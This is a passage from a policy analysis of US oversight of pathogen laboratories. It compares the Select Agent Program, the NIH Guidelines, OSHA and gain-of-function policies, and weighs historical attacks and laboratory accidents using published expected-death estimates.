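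A fixed list is also poorly suited to organisms that do not exist yet. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this the program's main weakness, because the worst accidents might come from engineered pathogens that are not on any list. Canada's licensing also covers work with such pathogens. American proposals to judge each project by its risk have not taken effect, and the two researchers could not determine why.

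### The rules for everything else

NIH first issued its Guidelines in the 1970s, when scientists had just learned to join DNA from different species. The Guidelines cover work with recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that researchers have combined or made. An institution bound by the Guidelines must apply them to all such work, including projects that NIH does not fund.

The institution appoints a biosafety committee of at least five people, at least two of whom have no other connection with it. The committee reviews experiments and sets the containment level. Significant accidents and violations must be reported to NIH within 30 days, and exposures in a high-containment laboratory must be reported immediately. Since June 2025, institutions have also had to post committee meeting minutes online, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH can withdraw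 funding from an institution that breaks the rules. But most committee members usually work for the institution whose projects they review, which is one reason GAO, as summarized by Safety+Health, called oversight of high-containment laboratories "self-policing" in 2014.

Whether the Guidelines apply depends on the technique a researcher uses. A researcher who adds a harmless gene to a mild virus may need the committee's approval, while a colleague who grows an unmodified deadly virus does not. This made sense in the 1970s, when people worried about the new technique itself, but technique is now a poor guide to danger.

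The CDC/NIH biosafety manual covers research on natural pathogens as well as engineered ones. Institutions commonly adopt it as policy, and funders or regulators can require researchers to follow it.

Workplace safety law is the only other layer of oversight that covers laboratories without federal funding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can act against an employer who exposes staff to a recognized hazard likely to cause death or serious injury. It has a detailed standard for bloodborne infections but has never issued a permanent general standard for airborne ones. In 2025 it could fine an employer up to about $16,500 for a serious violation, or ten times that for a willful or repeated one. The law protects employees, so it largely does not cover an outbreak among a laboratory's neighbors.

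OSHA can fine private laboratories but not federal ones, and it covers employees of state universities only in states that run their own OSHA-approved programs. The federal exemption from fines fits the preference claim, but it also applies to nearly every federal office and warehouse, so it probably reflects how the government treats itself as an employer more than any fondness for research.

Grant conditions can require almost anything, because nobody has to accept the money. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research works through such conditions. But these conditions do not bind a laboratory that never applies for a grant.

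### Three laboratories

A state university that wants to study the plague bacterium must register with the CDC, put its staff through the FBI check and pass an inspection before the bacteria arrive. Because plague is in Tier 1, the university also needs extra security and a health program for the staff. If the researchers alter the bacterium's genes and the university has NIH money for such work, its biosafety committee must approve the project. In that case, the university would have to report an accidental exposure to both the Select Agent Program and NIH.

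A second university has an NIH grant to study a natural hantavirus. The university does not have to register. As long as nobody engineers the virus, the NIH Guidelines do not apply either, so they require no committee review and no report to NIH if a worker is exposed. The manual recommends high containment, which the grant or the university's own policy may make compulsory. According to McCook's *Congress admits biosafety gaps*, GAO described this gap to Congress in 2007, when laboratories working with hantavirus or SARS did not have to report mishaps. The SARS virus has since been added to the select agent list, but hantaviruses were still not on it in 2024.

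A company that studies the same hantavirus with its own money may engineer the virus without committee review, because it has no NIH funding to lose. It needs a federal permit to import the virus, and it must obey workplace safety law. It must tell OSHA about an employee's exposure only if the employee dies or is hospitalized. Many companies follow the manual and the Guidelines anyway, since an outbreak could ruin them. Nobody knows how many do not, because no agency counts the private laboratories that work with unlisted pathogens.

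Expected harm partly explains the difference between the plague laboratory and the others, since plague can spread between people and most hantaviruses do not. Harm can't explain the difference between the second university and the company once both start to engineer the virus, because the virus and the possible accident are then the same. Fear of an enemy can't explain it either. The company escapes because federal agencies impose most of their safety rules as conditions on grants.

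### What became of GAO's recommendations

In its 2009 call for a national strategy, GAO asked the president's national security adviser to choose one body to evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government. That body would determine how many laboratories the country needed, how many it had and what risks they posed together, and would develop national standards for designing, building and running them. The White House staff did not comment on the draft. In 2012 they disagreed with the recommendation, and GAO closed it as not implemented.

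GAO's other recommendations in that report went to the health and agriculture departments, which made more progress on accidents than on hostile insiders. GAO credits both departments with clarifying what counts as an exposure and setting up a way to share lessons from accidents, although the only mechanism it names is a hotline for anonymous complaints. Neither department evaluated how programs to vet insiders affected the people working in laboratories. The agriculture department also reported no investment in technology to stop insiders from misusing its stocks. GAO counts the health department's work on inventories as done, but its explanation concerns the definition of exposure and the hotline, neither of which tracks inventory.

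If officials cared much more about enemies than about accidents, we would expect the opposite result, so this is modest evidence against the claim that they do. The evidence would be stronger if the recommendations had been equally hard to carry out, but rewriting a definition is much easier than tracking every tube in a freezer.

After the laboratory accidents of 2014 and 2015, GAO reviewed the government's own laboratories, covering eight departments and 15 of their agencies. Three departments and five agencies had no policy for managing dangerous agents in high-containment laboratories, and others had policies with gaps. Only three departments routinely inspected their laboratories, although nearly all the agencies did. In 2016 GAO made 33 recommendations.

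Many of these recommendations led to changes, though slowly. By 2022, the Department of Agriculture had carried out all five recommendations addressed to it. Its laboratories must now report incidents to senior officials within two business days. The Defense Department extended its inventory rules beyond select agents and began looking for trends in inspection results.

GAO closed one of its recommendations to the Defense Department as not implemented. Senior department officials receive a summary of significant findings from inspections of select agent laboratories, and GAO wanted them to receive the results for other military laboratories too. The department agreed at first and now requires inspections of those laboratories at least twice a year, but the results go no higher than the laboratory's commander or director. So although both kinds of laboratory are inspected, senior officials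 hear about problems mainly in those that work with agents on a list Congress created with terrorists in mind. Select agents are also more dangerous on average, which may justify some of the difference.

As of 2026, there is still no single body that oversees laboratory safety in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, which covers the July 2026 policy, again finds no overarching law with penalties beyond the Select Agent Program. In January 2026, GAO asked the health department to publish more about how it reviews the risks of pathogen research, including how many higher-risk projects it supports. GAO reports that the department neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation remains open.

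### NIH rewrites its rules

The largest change under way is NIH's reform of its biosafety rules, announced in September 2025. NIH held six regional listening sessions and published a draft policy in August 2026 to replace the Guidelines. Comments are open until October 19, 2026, and the new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

The draft would close the gap that leaves out the natural hantavirus. It covers natural pathogens that cause human disease, most genetically modified organisms, toxins and prions. It would apply to any institution that receives NIH money, including the institution's work that NIH does not fund, and to NIH's own laboratories. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), each institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance, valid for up to four years, before it could do the research. Institutions with high-containment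 laboratories would need a biosafety officer.

Under the draft, institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. For high-containment laboratories, this requirement would cover equipment failures even when the backup worked. Institutions would also have to post incident reports online, including those on minor incidents that never go to NIH. At present the public can get incident reports from NIH through freedom of information requests. The draft also creates a national center to collect confidential reports of near misses, which NIH promises not to use against an institution unless someone was infected or the agent escaped into the environment. If laboratories trust that promise, their reports could reveal a common fault before it causes an outbreak.

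The draft also relaxes some rules. A comparison from NIH (2026) shows that one committee member or a small group could approve several kinds of low-risk work that now needs the full committee's approval. The rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants. An exposure at level 2 would no longer have to be reported to NIH unless the worker required treatment specific to the agent.

If NIH adopts the policy, it will be hard to reconcile with a strong version of the preference claim, because a research funder will have tightened accident rules for research it funds and conducts, even though no enemy is involved. But extending the rules to natural pathogens took nearly 50 years, and the penalty for breaking them would still be the loss of NIH funding. The company with the hantavirus would have no new duties, since NIH can only encourage it to follow the policy. NIH would also still oversee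 the safety of research that it funds or conducts itself.

### Proposals for a single agency

The Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) proposes taking oversight away from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. It cites the specialized regulators that the United States already has for aviation and nuclear power. NTI (2025), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also wants Congress to create a national agency, partly because scattered responsibilities leave gaps in the oversight of research that could help attackers.

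The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* argues that each existing body notices only the problems its own tools can handle. A scientist whose organism isn't a select agent may conclude that security doesn't concern her. The paper calls for an institution that covers private research and can design new kinds of rules, test them and replace them when they fail. It leaves open where in the government to put this institution. A congressional commission on biotechnology unanimously reached a similar conclusion in April 2025.

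Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in early 2026. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) explains that the bill would give the White House 90 days to review biological oversight. A plan for closing the gaps would follow, and it might propose a new agency. The bill's most concrete requirement is aimed at attackers. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers for "bad actors" and their orders for dangerous pathogens, according to Cotton's press release, quoted in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Laboratory safety reform may therefore become law as part of a security bill, as it did in 2002.

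Some scientists reply that central control would add paperwork without making laboratories safer. A local committee knows the building, the equipment and the people. A distant agency tends to write rules for the worst case and apply them to everyone. The 2010 order that created Tier 1 noted concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. The Select Agent Program's record gives the objection some support. In 2024 the program approved 960 changes to existing registrations, mostly revisions to a laboratory's stated work. It did not approve one application from 2019 until 2024, although the applicant may have caused some of the delay.

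Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations. If the burden drove them out, the country may have lost useful research. But the withdrawals also left fewer places where a select agent can escape, which could count as a success. The three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the program may have hindered biodefense research but find the evidence limited and mixed. Better evidence might exist if the departments had carried out the evaluation of vetting programs that GAO asked for in 2009.

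Biosafety professionals have a stake in both sides of this argument because they enforce the rules and also complete the paperwork. ABSA International (2026), their professional association, surveyed them about how far NIH's oversight should extend and where NIH could simplify the review of well-understood, low-risk work. The NIH draft is intended to broaden the rules while easing them for the lowest-risk work.

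Whether a single agency would add to laboratories' burden depends largely on what it replaced. The university with the engineered plague bacterium now answers to two federal offices for the same experiment, whereas one agency could take a single application and a single incident report. But Congress would have to take powers away from the CDC, NIH and the Department of Agriculture. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, which proposes such an agency, acknowledges that creating it would be politically difficult. If the existing agencies kept their powers, the new one would add a sixth layer of rules for laboratories.

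## Whether attacks or accidents were the greater danger

Stricter laboratory rules are justified only if accidents could cause serious harm, and biodefense spending was excessive only if attacks were less of a threat than officials feared. The past gives only some guidance, because the deadliest events were wartime attacks in the 1940s and two pandemics whose causes remain disputed. The rest of the answer depends on calculations, and published calculations of the risk from accidents differ by a factor of millions.

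### The record of attacks

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put *Salmonella* in salad bars at ten restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, hoping to keep residents from voting in a county election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Health officials first suspected careless food handlers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate a year later, after Rajneesh accused his deputies and investigators found a matching culture in the commune's laboratory. If he had not accused them, the outbreak might still be attributed to poor hygiene, so lists of known attacks are probably incomplete.

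Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group with trained scientists among its members, tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they used a strain that vets use to vaccinate livestock, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. A more dangerous strain might not have been enough, because the group also had trouble producing and spraying the material. It had more success with sarin, a nerve gas, killing more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

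In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Only the anthrax letters killed anyone. A separate list of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 includes one death.

States have killed far more people with biological weapons than terrorists have. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of actual or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Records of these attacks are sparse, and most cases predate the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

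### The record of accidents

| Accident | People infected | Deaths | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1977 | Millions | Perhaps 700,000 | Strong that someone had stored the virus; weak on how it got out |
| Smallpox, Birmingham, England, 1978 | 2 | 1 | Strong on the source; the route is disputed |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | At least 77 | At least 66 | Strong |
| SARS, Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, 2003–2004 | 11 | 1 | Strong |
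| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, England, 2007 | None; livestock on eight farms | 0 | Strong on the site; likely route known |
| Anthrax, bird flu and Ebola lapses at the CDC, 2014 | None confirmed | 0 | Strong |
| Live anthrax shipments by the US Army, found in 2015 | None confirmed | 0 | Strong |
| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | More than 10,000 | None reported | Official investigation |

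In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists kept tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, researchers mapped the victims and found that nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. If a government could deny for 13 years an accident that killed at least 66 people in a large city, it could probably hide smaller ones completely.

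The 1977 influenza matters most to the death count because it spread around the world. It belonged to a family of viruses that had vanished twenty years earlier, and its genes closely matched those of strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so this one had almost certainly spent the intervening years in a freezer. It could have escaped from a laboratory or from a trial of a live vaccine, and either would make it a research accident. Fouchier points out in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that scientists at the time worked with little containment and tested live strains on people, and he concludes that nobody knows what happened. The commonly quoted estimate of 700,000 deaths is rough.

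The SARS accidents were much smaller. A student in Singapore who was working on West Nile virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample, and a researcher in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up a spill. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing, researchers caught the virus because their laboratory had failed to inactivate it, and they carried it home. Nine people fell ill, and one researcher's mother died.

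At Pirbright, the virus probably leaked from old drains on a site that a government-funded institute shared with a vaccine company. At Lanzhou, the source was a vaccine factory rather than a research laboratory. The factory had used expired disinfectant, so its exhaust carried live bacteria over the neighborhood.

In 2014, CDC staff sent out anthrax and Ebola samples that they wrongly believed were dead, and a flu sample that seemed harmless but contained a deadly bird flu. The following year, the Army discovered that one of its laboratories in Utah had made the same mistake with anthrax for more than a decade, sending live spores to nearly 200 laboratories. Many of those laboratories had wanted dead spores for developing detectors, so biodefense work itself had led to these accidents.

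Smaller accidents are common. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented human exposures to high-consequence pathogens worldwide between 1975 and 2016, with few deaths. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories filed 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, which included 11 infections. None of the infected people died or infected anyone else.

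Since the early 1970s, confirmed accidents have killed about 70 people, most of them at Sverdlovsk, while terrorists and criminals have killed about six with biological agents. Attacks have killed far more people than accidents if the Second World War is included, but accidents are ahead again if the 1977 influenza is also counted.

### Where the question of COVID-19's origin stands

COVID-19 could outweigh everything else in the record, but its origin is still unresolved in late 2026. The main public evidence of American intelligence agencies' views is a January 2025 memo from the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates their analysis. A lawsuit forced the memo's release in 2026. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favors the laboratory explanation, quotes the main passages. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) summarizes the scientific evidence, including the findings of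 a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) sets out the administration's position.

| Who | Explanation favored | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Contact with an infected animal | Low, when first published in 2021 |
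| WHO advisory group, June 2025 | Spread from animals, directly from bats or through another species | No formal level; "best supported" by available data |
| White House | Laboratory leak | Presented as fact |

The memo also mentions that two agencies had changed their confidence because of new reporting, but their names remain blacked out. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately estimated in 2020 that a laboratory origin was 80 to 95 percent likely.

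Virologists who study the question mostly favor an animal origin for Covid-19. The earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan. Later work found traces of the virus and of susceptible wild animals in the same part of the market, though nobody has found an infected animal there. Michael Worobey, who worked on these studies, told NPR that the chance of such a cluster of cases after a laboratory leak was 1 in 10,000. That figure depends on how well the known cases represent all the early ones, and doctors may have looked harder for cases linked to the market.

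The laboratory explanation has gaps too. American intelligence agencies found no direct evidence of a specific accident, or that the Wuhan Institute of Virology held the virus or a close enough ancestor before the pandemic, according to Al Jazeera's *The White House reveals new leads on the spread of coronavirus*, published in Arabic in August 2026. The agencies agreed that the virus was not developed as a weapon. China has not shared much of the information that could settle the matter. Access to US government files is also still disputed. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a retired CIA officer disputed the intelligence director's claim to be unable to release more.

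Even a small probability of a laboratory origin greatly increases the expected deaths from accidents. The WHO estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Someone who gives a laboratory origin only a 10 percent probability should count 1.5 million expected deaths toward accidents, many times the total for every confirmed accident and attack described above. But stricter inspection of American laboratories would not have prevented an accident in Wuhan. The United States could at most have set conditions on the research it funded there.

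### Calculating expected deaths from accidents

Large accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. Analysts instead break the danger into steps and multiply:

Expected deaths per year = *N* × *p* × *q* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories doing the work, *p* is the chance that someone in one laboratory becomes infected in a year, *q* is the chance that the infection spreads out of control, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

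Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied this method to experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. For a single laboratory, the calculation runs as follows:

1. American laboratories with select agents recorded four infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, so *p* is about 0.2 percent.
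2. Models of influenza put *q* between 5 and 60 percent. The chance of starting a pandemic is therefore between 0.01 and 0.12 percent a year.
3. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If between 1 and 60 percent of those infected die, *D* is between 17 million and 1.6 billion.
4. Multiplying the low values gives about 1,700 expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. The high values give about 1.9 million.

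The published range, 2,000 to 1.4 million, differs only because of rounding. (The article gives the lowest death toll of a pandemic as 2 million, apparently a misprint, since its inputs and its final result both require nearly ten times that.) An expected toll of 1,700 a year means a one in 10,000 annual chance of a pandemic that kills 17 million people. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories working on such viruses in 2017, which would bring the lower figure to about 24,000 a year worldwide.

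Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that their numbers could be too high, because many of these laboratories have extra safeguards and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The numbers could also be too low, because the four infections all happened at level 3 but the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who does these experiments, objected that they had ignored the precautions in his laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he started from a rate of less than one infection in 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by 10 for airtight cabinets and trained staff, then reduced it by 65 percent for vaccination and by another 80 percent for prompt antiviral treatment. With ten workers, this gives less than one infection in a million years. He assumed that if an infection did occur,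 vaccine and drugs would cut the chance of spread a hundredfold, quarantine would cut it another hundredfold, and the virus's poor adaptation to humans would halve it.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Spread after an infection | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% |
| Average wait for a pandemic from one laboratory | 800 to 10,000 years | At least 33 billion years |

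Fouchier's changes to the risk calculation lower the estimated probability of a pandemic by a factor of about 40 million. Even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, a toll he considered unrealistic, the expected loss would be less than 0.05 deaths a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby answered in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) that no data supported the factor of 10 for better equipment or the factor of 100 for quarantine. They estimated that vaccines and drugs make an infected worker at most five to eight times less infectious, rather than a hundred times. The absence of viral infections is also weak evidence of a low rate, because when no infections occur in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.15 percent, close to their original figure.

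Fouchier also noted that no one had caught influenza in a decade of transmission studies. But if all 14 laboratories had worked for ten years, each with a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per year, the chance of seeing no infections would still have been about three in four.

The main weakness in Fouchier's calculation is that it multiplies the effects of the safeguards as if they failed independently. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. In the CDC's 2014 incidents, dangerous material left containment because staff thought it was safe, so the original laboratory's equipment could not protect the people who received it. If 1 infection in 100 (an invented figure) bypassed the safeguards in this way, and each of those had a 5 percent chance of spreading, the overall chance of spread would be at least 0.05 percent. That is 200 times Fouchier's lower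 figure, however well his precautions worked in the other 99 cases.

Fouchier's argument about the virus itself is stronger, since a strain adapted to ferrets might be mild in people. But as Lipsitch and Inglesby replied, if only a quarter of such strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by a factor of four, not by millions. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, put the chance of an escape that leads to a pandemic at about 3 in 100,000, much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. A wait of 33 billion years is not credible, though the risk at a well-run laboratory is probably below the range Lipsitch and Inglesby gave.

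### What Gryphon Scientific found

NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent assessment of gain-of-function experiments while the government paused funding for them, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The firm mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones. Casagrande (2016) summarized the results in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. A modified influenza virus would be more dangerous than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected. Every other combination of traits the firm studied posed less risk than the natural 1918 virus, which is not in Tier 1.

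Gryphon also compared accidents with theft and sabotage at the same laboratories. An infected worker may be spotted and isolated quickly, but someone secretly infected by a thief will go about normal life, which makes an outbreak much more likely. Casagrande calculated that one such covert infection every 50 to 200 years would equal the total risk from accidents. He concluded that security deserved as much consideration as safety.

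This is the most direct comparison of the two dangers, and it doesn't justify neglecting either. But it covers only attacks that begin at a research laboratory, usually with an insider. The way to prevent those is to control staff and samples better, whereas most biodefense money went to treating victims afterward.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie take absolute numbers from Gryphon's full report. Gryphon estimates a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 percent that American research of this kind causes a pandemic, and 4 million to 80 million deaths from an escaped natural influenza strain. Multiplying these gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. These figures are less reliable than Gryphon's rankings because the range is wide and the firm designed its study for comparisons.

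### Calculating expected deaths from attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie base their estimate for attacks on history. They assume one incident a year that kills 1 to 10 people, a 10 percent yearly chance of one that kills 100 to 1,000, and a 1 percent yearly chance of one that kills 10,000 to 100,000. These assumptions imply about 110 to 1,100 deaths a year worldwide, with the deadliest category accounting for 90 percent of the total.

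These inputs require a lot of judgment. The estimate for biological warfare uses half the historical rate of about 20 percent a year, because many cases came from wars between great powers. One of the events used to judge the size of an attack was an anthrax release that killed at least 66 people. That description fits Sverdlovsk, so a laboratory accident seems to have helped set the estimate for warfare.

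Historical averages also leave out attacks larger than any so far. To include them, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a power law, a formula in which events become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. They assume the probability that an attack kills at least *x* people is *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. With one attack a year and a largest possible toll of *M*, the expected number of deaths is about 2√*M* a year. If no attack could kill more than 10,000 people, that is 200 deaths a year. If an attack could kill all 7 billion people then alive, it is about 170,000, almost all from attacks larger than any that have happened.

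The formula also fits the record of small attacks badly. It predicts that about 19 of the 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014 would have killed five or more people, but only one did. Adjusting the estimate to reflect that only one incident in 42 killed anyone would reduce it from 170,000 to about 4,000.

Better data would only partly solve this problem, because attackers make choices. If laboratories double their working hours and change nothing else, they can expect roughly twice as many spills. Attackers, however, look for weak points, learn from others' failures and may change plans when defenses improve. Twenty years without an attack could mean that nobody tried, that defenses deterred would-be attackers, or that someone is still preparing. One government's decision to restart a weapons program could change the danger within months. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of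 these experiments, notes that risks from malicious actors may be impossible to estimate with confidence for this reason.

### Accidents inside weapons programs

An accident in a weapons program belongs partly to each category. Sverdlovsk was a failure of laboratory safety, but the laboratory existed to prepare for attack, and secrecy delayed the response. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response, told Axios that this kind of accident worries him more than a state's decision to use a biological weapon (*A convergence of biological risks*). He has since founded a company that detects biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the knowledge to make and use traditional biological weapons.

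The United States can't send CDC inspectors to a laboratory in another country's weapons program, so preventing an accident there takes intelligence work and arms control, the tools it uses against adversaries. For the government that runs the laboratory, the accident comes from research it favors. The Soviet cover-up is a clear case of a state protecting its own program at the expense of the people living nearby.

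### Whether the spending was out of proportion

The data can't show that biodefense received too much money. Programs solely for biodefense cost about $1 billion a year, and American agencies commonly value a prevented death at roughly $10 million or more. At $10 million per death, the programs would have to prevent an average of 100 deaths a year to justify their cost. They would do so if, for example, there was a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that would kill 20,000 people, and the programs could halve that toll. A reasonable official could have believed this in 2002, and nothing since has refuted it.

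The case that laboratory safety received too little funding is stronger. By the figures in Gryphon's report, a hypothetical program that cost $100 million a year and removed a tenth of the accident risk from American research on potential pandemic viruses would prevent between 8 and 8,000 deaths a year. At the low end, its benefits would almost equal its cost, and at the high end they would far exceed it. This assumes that foreign deaths count as much as American ones and that the money would reduce accidents, an effect nobody has measured. By Fouchier's numbers, the program would be a waste at his laboratory, but his calculation doesn't apply to laboratories with weaker precautions.

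An extra dollar spent on laboratory safety would have prevented more deaths than one spent on biodefense if estimates like those of Lipsitch and Inglesby are even roughly right, cheap safety measures were still available, and either a catastrophic attack was unlikely or biodefense would have done little to limit the harm. Biodefense may have been the better use of that dollar if attackers had a realistic chance of starting a pandemic and drugs, vaccines and surveillance would have saved many of its victims. GovAI describes accidents as more frequent than misuse but usually less harmful, and misuse as often more severe. Someone who accepts that description could still favor spending on either one, because the comparison depends on how likely the worst events are, and that is where the evidence is weakest.

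## Rules on gain-of-function research from 2011 to 2026

### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. NIH had funded both teams. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but almost never spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so in nature. Defenders of such work argue that it shows which mutations to watch for in wild strains and which vaccines to prepare. Critics reply that safer methods, such as computer models or weakened viruses, could answer many of the same questions.

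The experiments raised fears of misuse and escape, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government addressed publication of the work before the risk of escape. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, asked the two journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. It dropped its objection in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared that year.

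### The dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014

The White House issued its first policy in the same month that the board changed its mind. The policy covered "dual use research of concern", research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to search their projects for work that used any of 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, and might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or more resistant to drugs. If they found any, they had to agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk. In September 2014, another policy required universities and other institutions to look for these projects themselves and set up committees to review them.

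Both policies defined danger by what a hostile person could do with the results, so the chance of a leak did not determine whether an experiment was covered. They also applied to only 15 agents and toxins. The list left out the SARS and MERS viruses, so a university could make a coronavirus more transmissible without triggering either policy.

The ferret experiments are a fairer test of the preference claim than most comparisons, because the same virus in the same laboratories created the risks of both misuse and accidents. The government had a general policy on misuse within four months of the advisory board's intervention. It moved more slowly on accidents. In early 2013 the health department began to weigh safety as well as security before funding similar H5N1 work, and nothing broader followed until late 2014. The difference in speed supports the claim, but only modestly, because the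 2012 policy mostly produced inventories and plans and banned nothing.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014 the CDC's accidents with anthrax and bird flu became public. That October the White House paused new federal funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS while it decided how to assess the risks and benefits. The Congressional Research Service attributes the decision to both the H5N1 dispute and the accidents, although the accidents did not involve gain-of-function experiments. The NIH institute that funds most infectious disease research sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects and contracts it thought the pause covered.

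Accidents in the government's own laboratories led it, within about four months, to pause funding for research it had chosen to support. After the anthrax letters, Congress took only weeks to bar certain people from possessing select agents and about eight months to pass the full registration law. The government therefore responded to the accidents about as fast as it had to the attack. The responses differed more in how long they lasted. The registration law is still in force, while the pause ended after a little over three years.

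### The review framework of 2017

In January 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told agencies how to review such research before funding it again. The health department published its framework that December, and funding resumed. No other department ever set up a review process under the guidance.

The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful and that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause severe disease. If NIH expected that proposed research would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it referred the proposal to a panel in the health department. The panel weighed the risks against the benefits and advised NIH, which made the final decision.

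The panel only ever reviewed "a handful" of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to Britschgi (2025) in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. Press reports in 2021 put the number reviewed at three. An official total is hard to establish because the department did not publish the panel's assessments or reveal how many researchers withdrew a proposal after a referral. The web page with information on approved projects is no longer active, according to the Congressional Research Service.

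The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in more than seven years, although the pause had prompted 18 letters in its first months. Supporters of the existing rules have taken the small number of projects as a sign that little such research is done and that the oversight is adequate. But some researchers may have moved to other topics. It's also likely that the definition was narrow and that NIH, which wanted to fund good proposals, decided for itself which ones met it.

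The best-known dispute over that definition concerns a study of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH funded from 2014 through an American nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance. Researchers there combined parts of different bat viruses, and the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics say that the pause should have stopped this work and that the 2017 panel should later have reviewed it. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the changes had not enhanced it in the relevant sense. NIH, which had already chosen to support the project, reportedly concluded that it met the criteria for neither the pause nor the panel's review.

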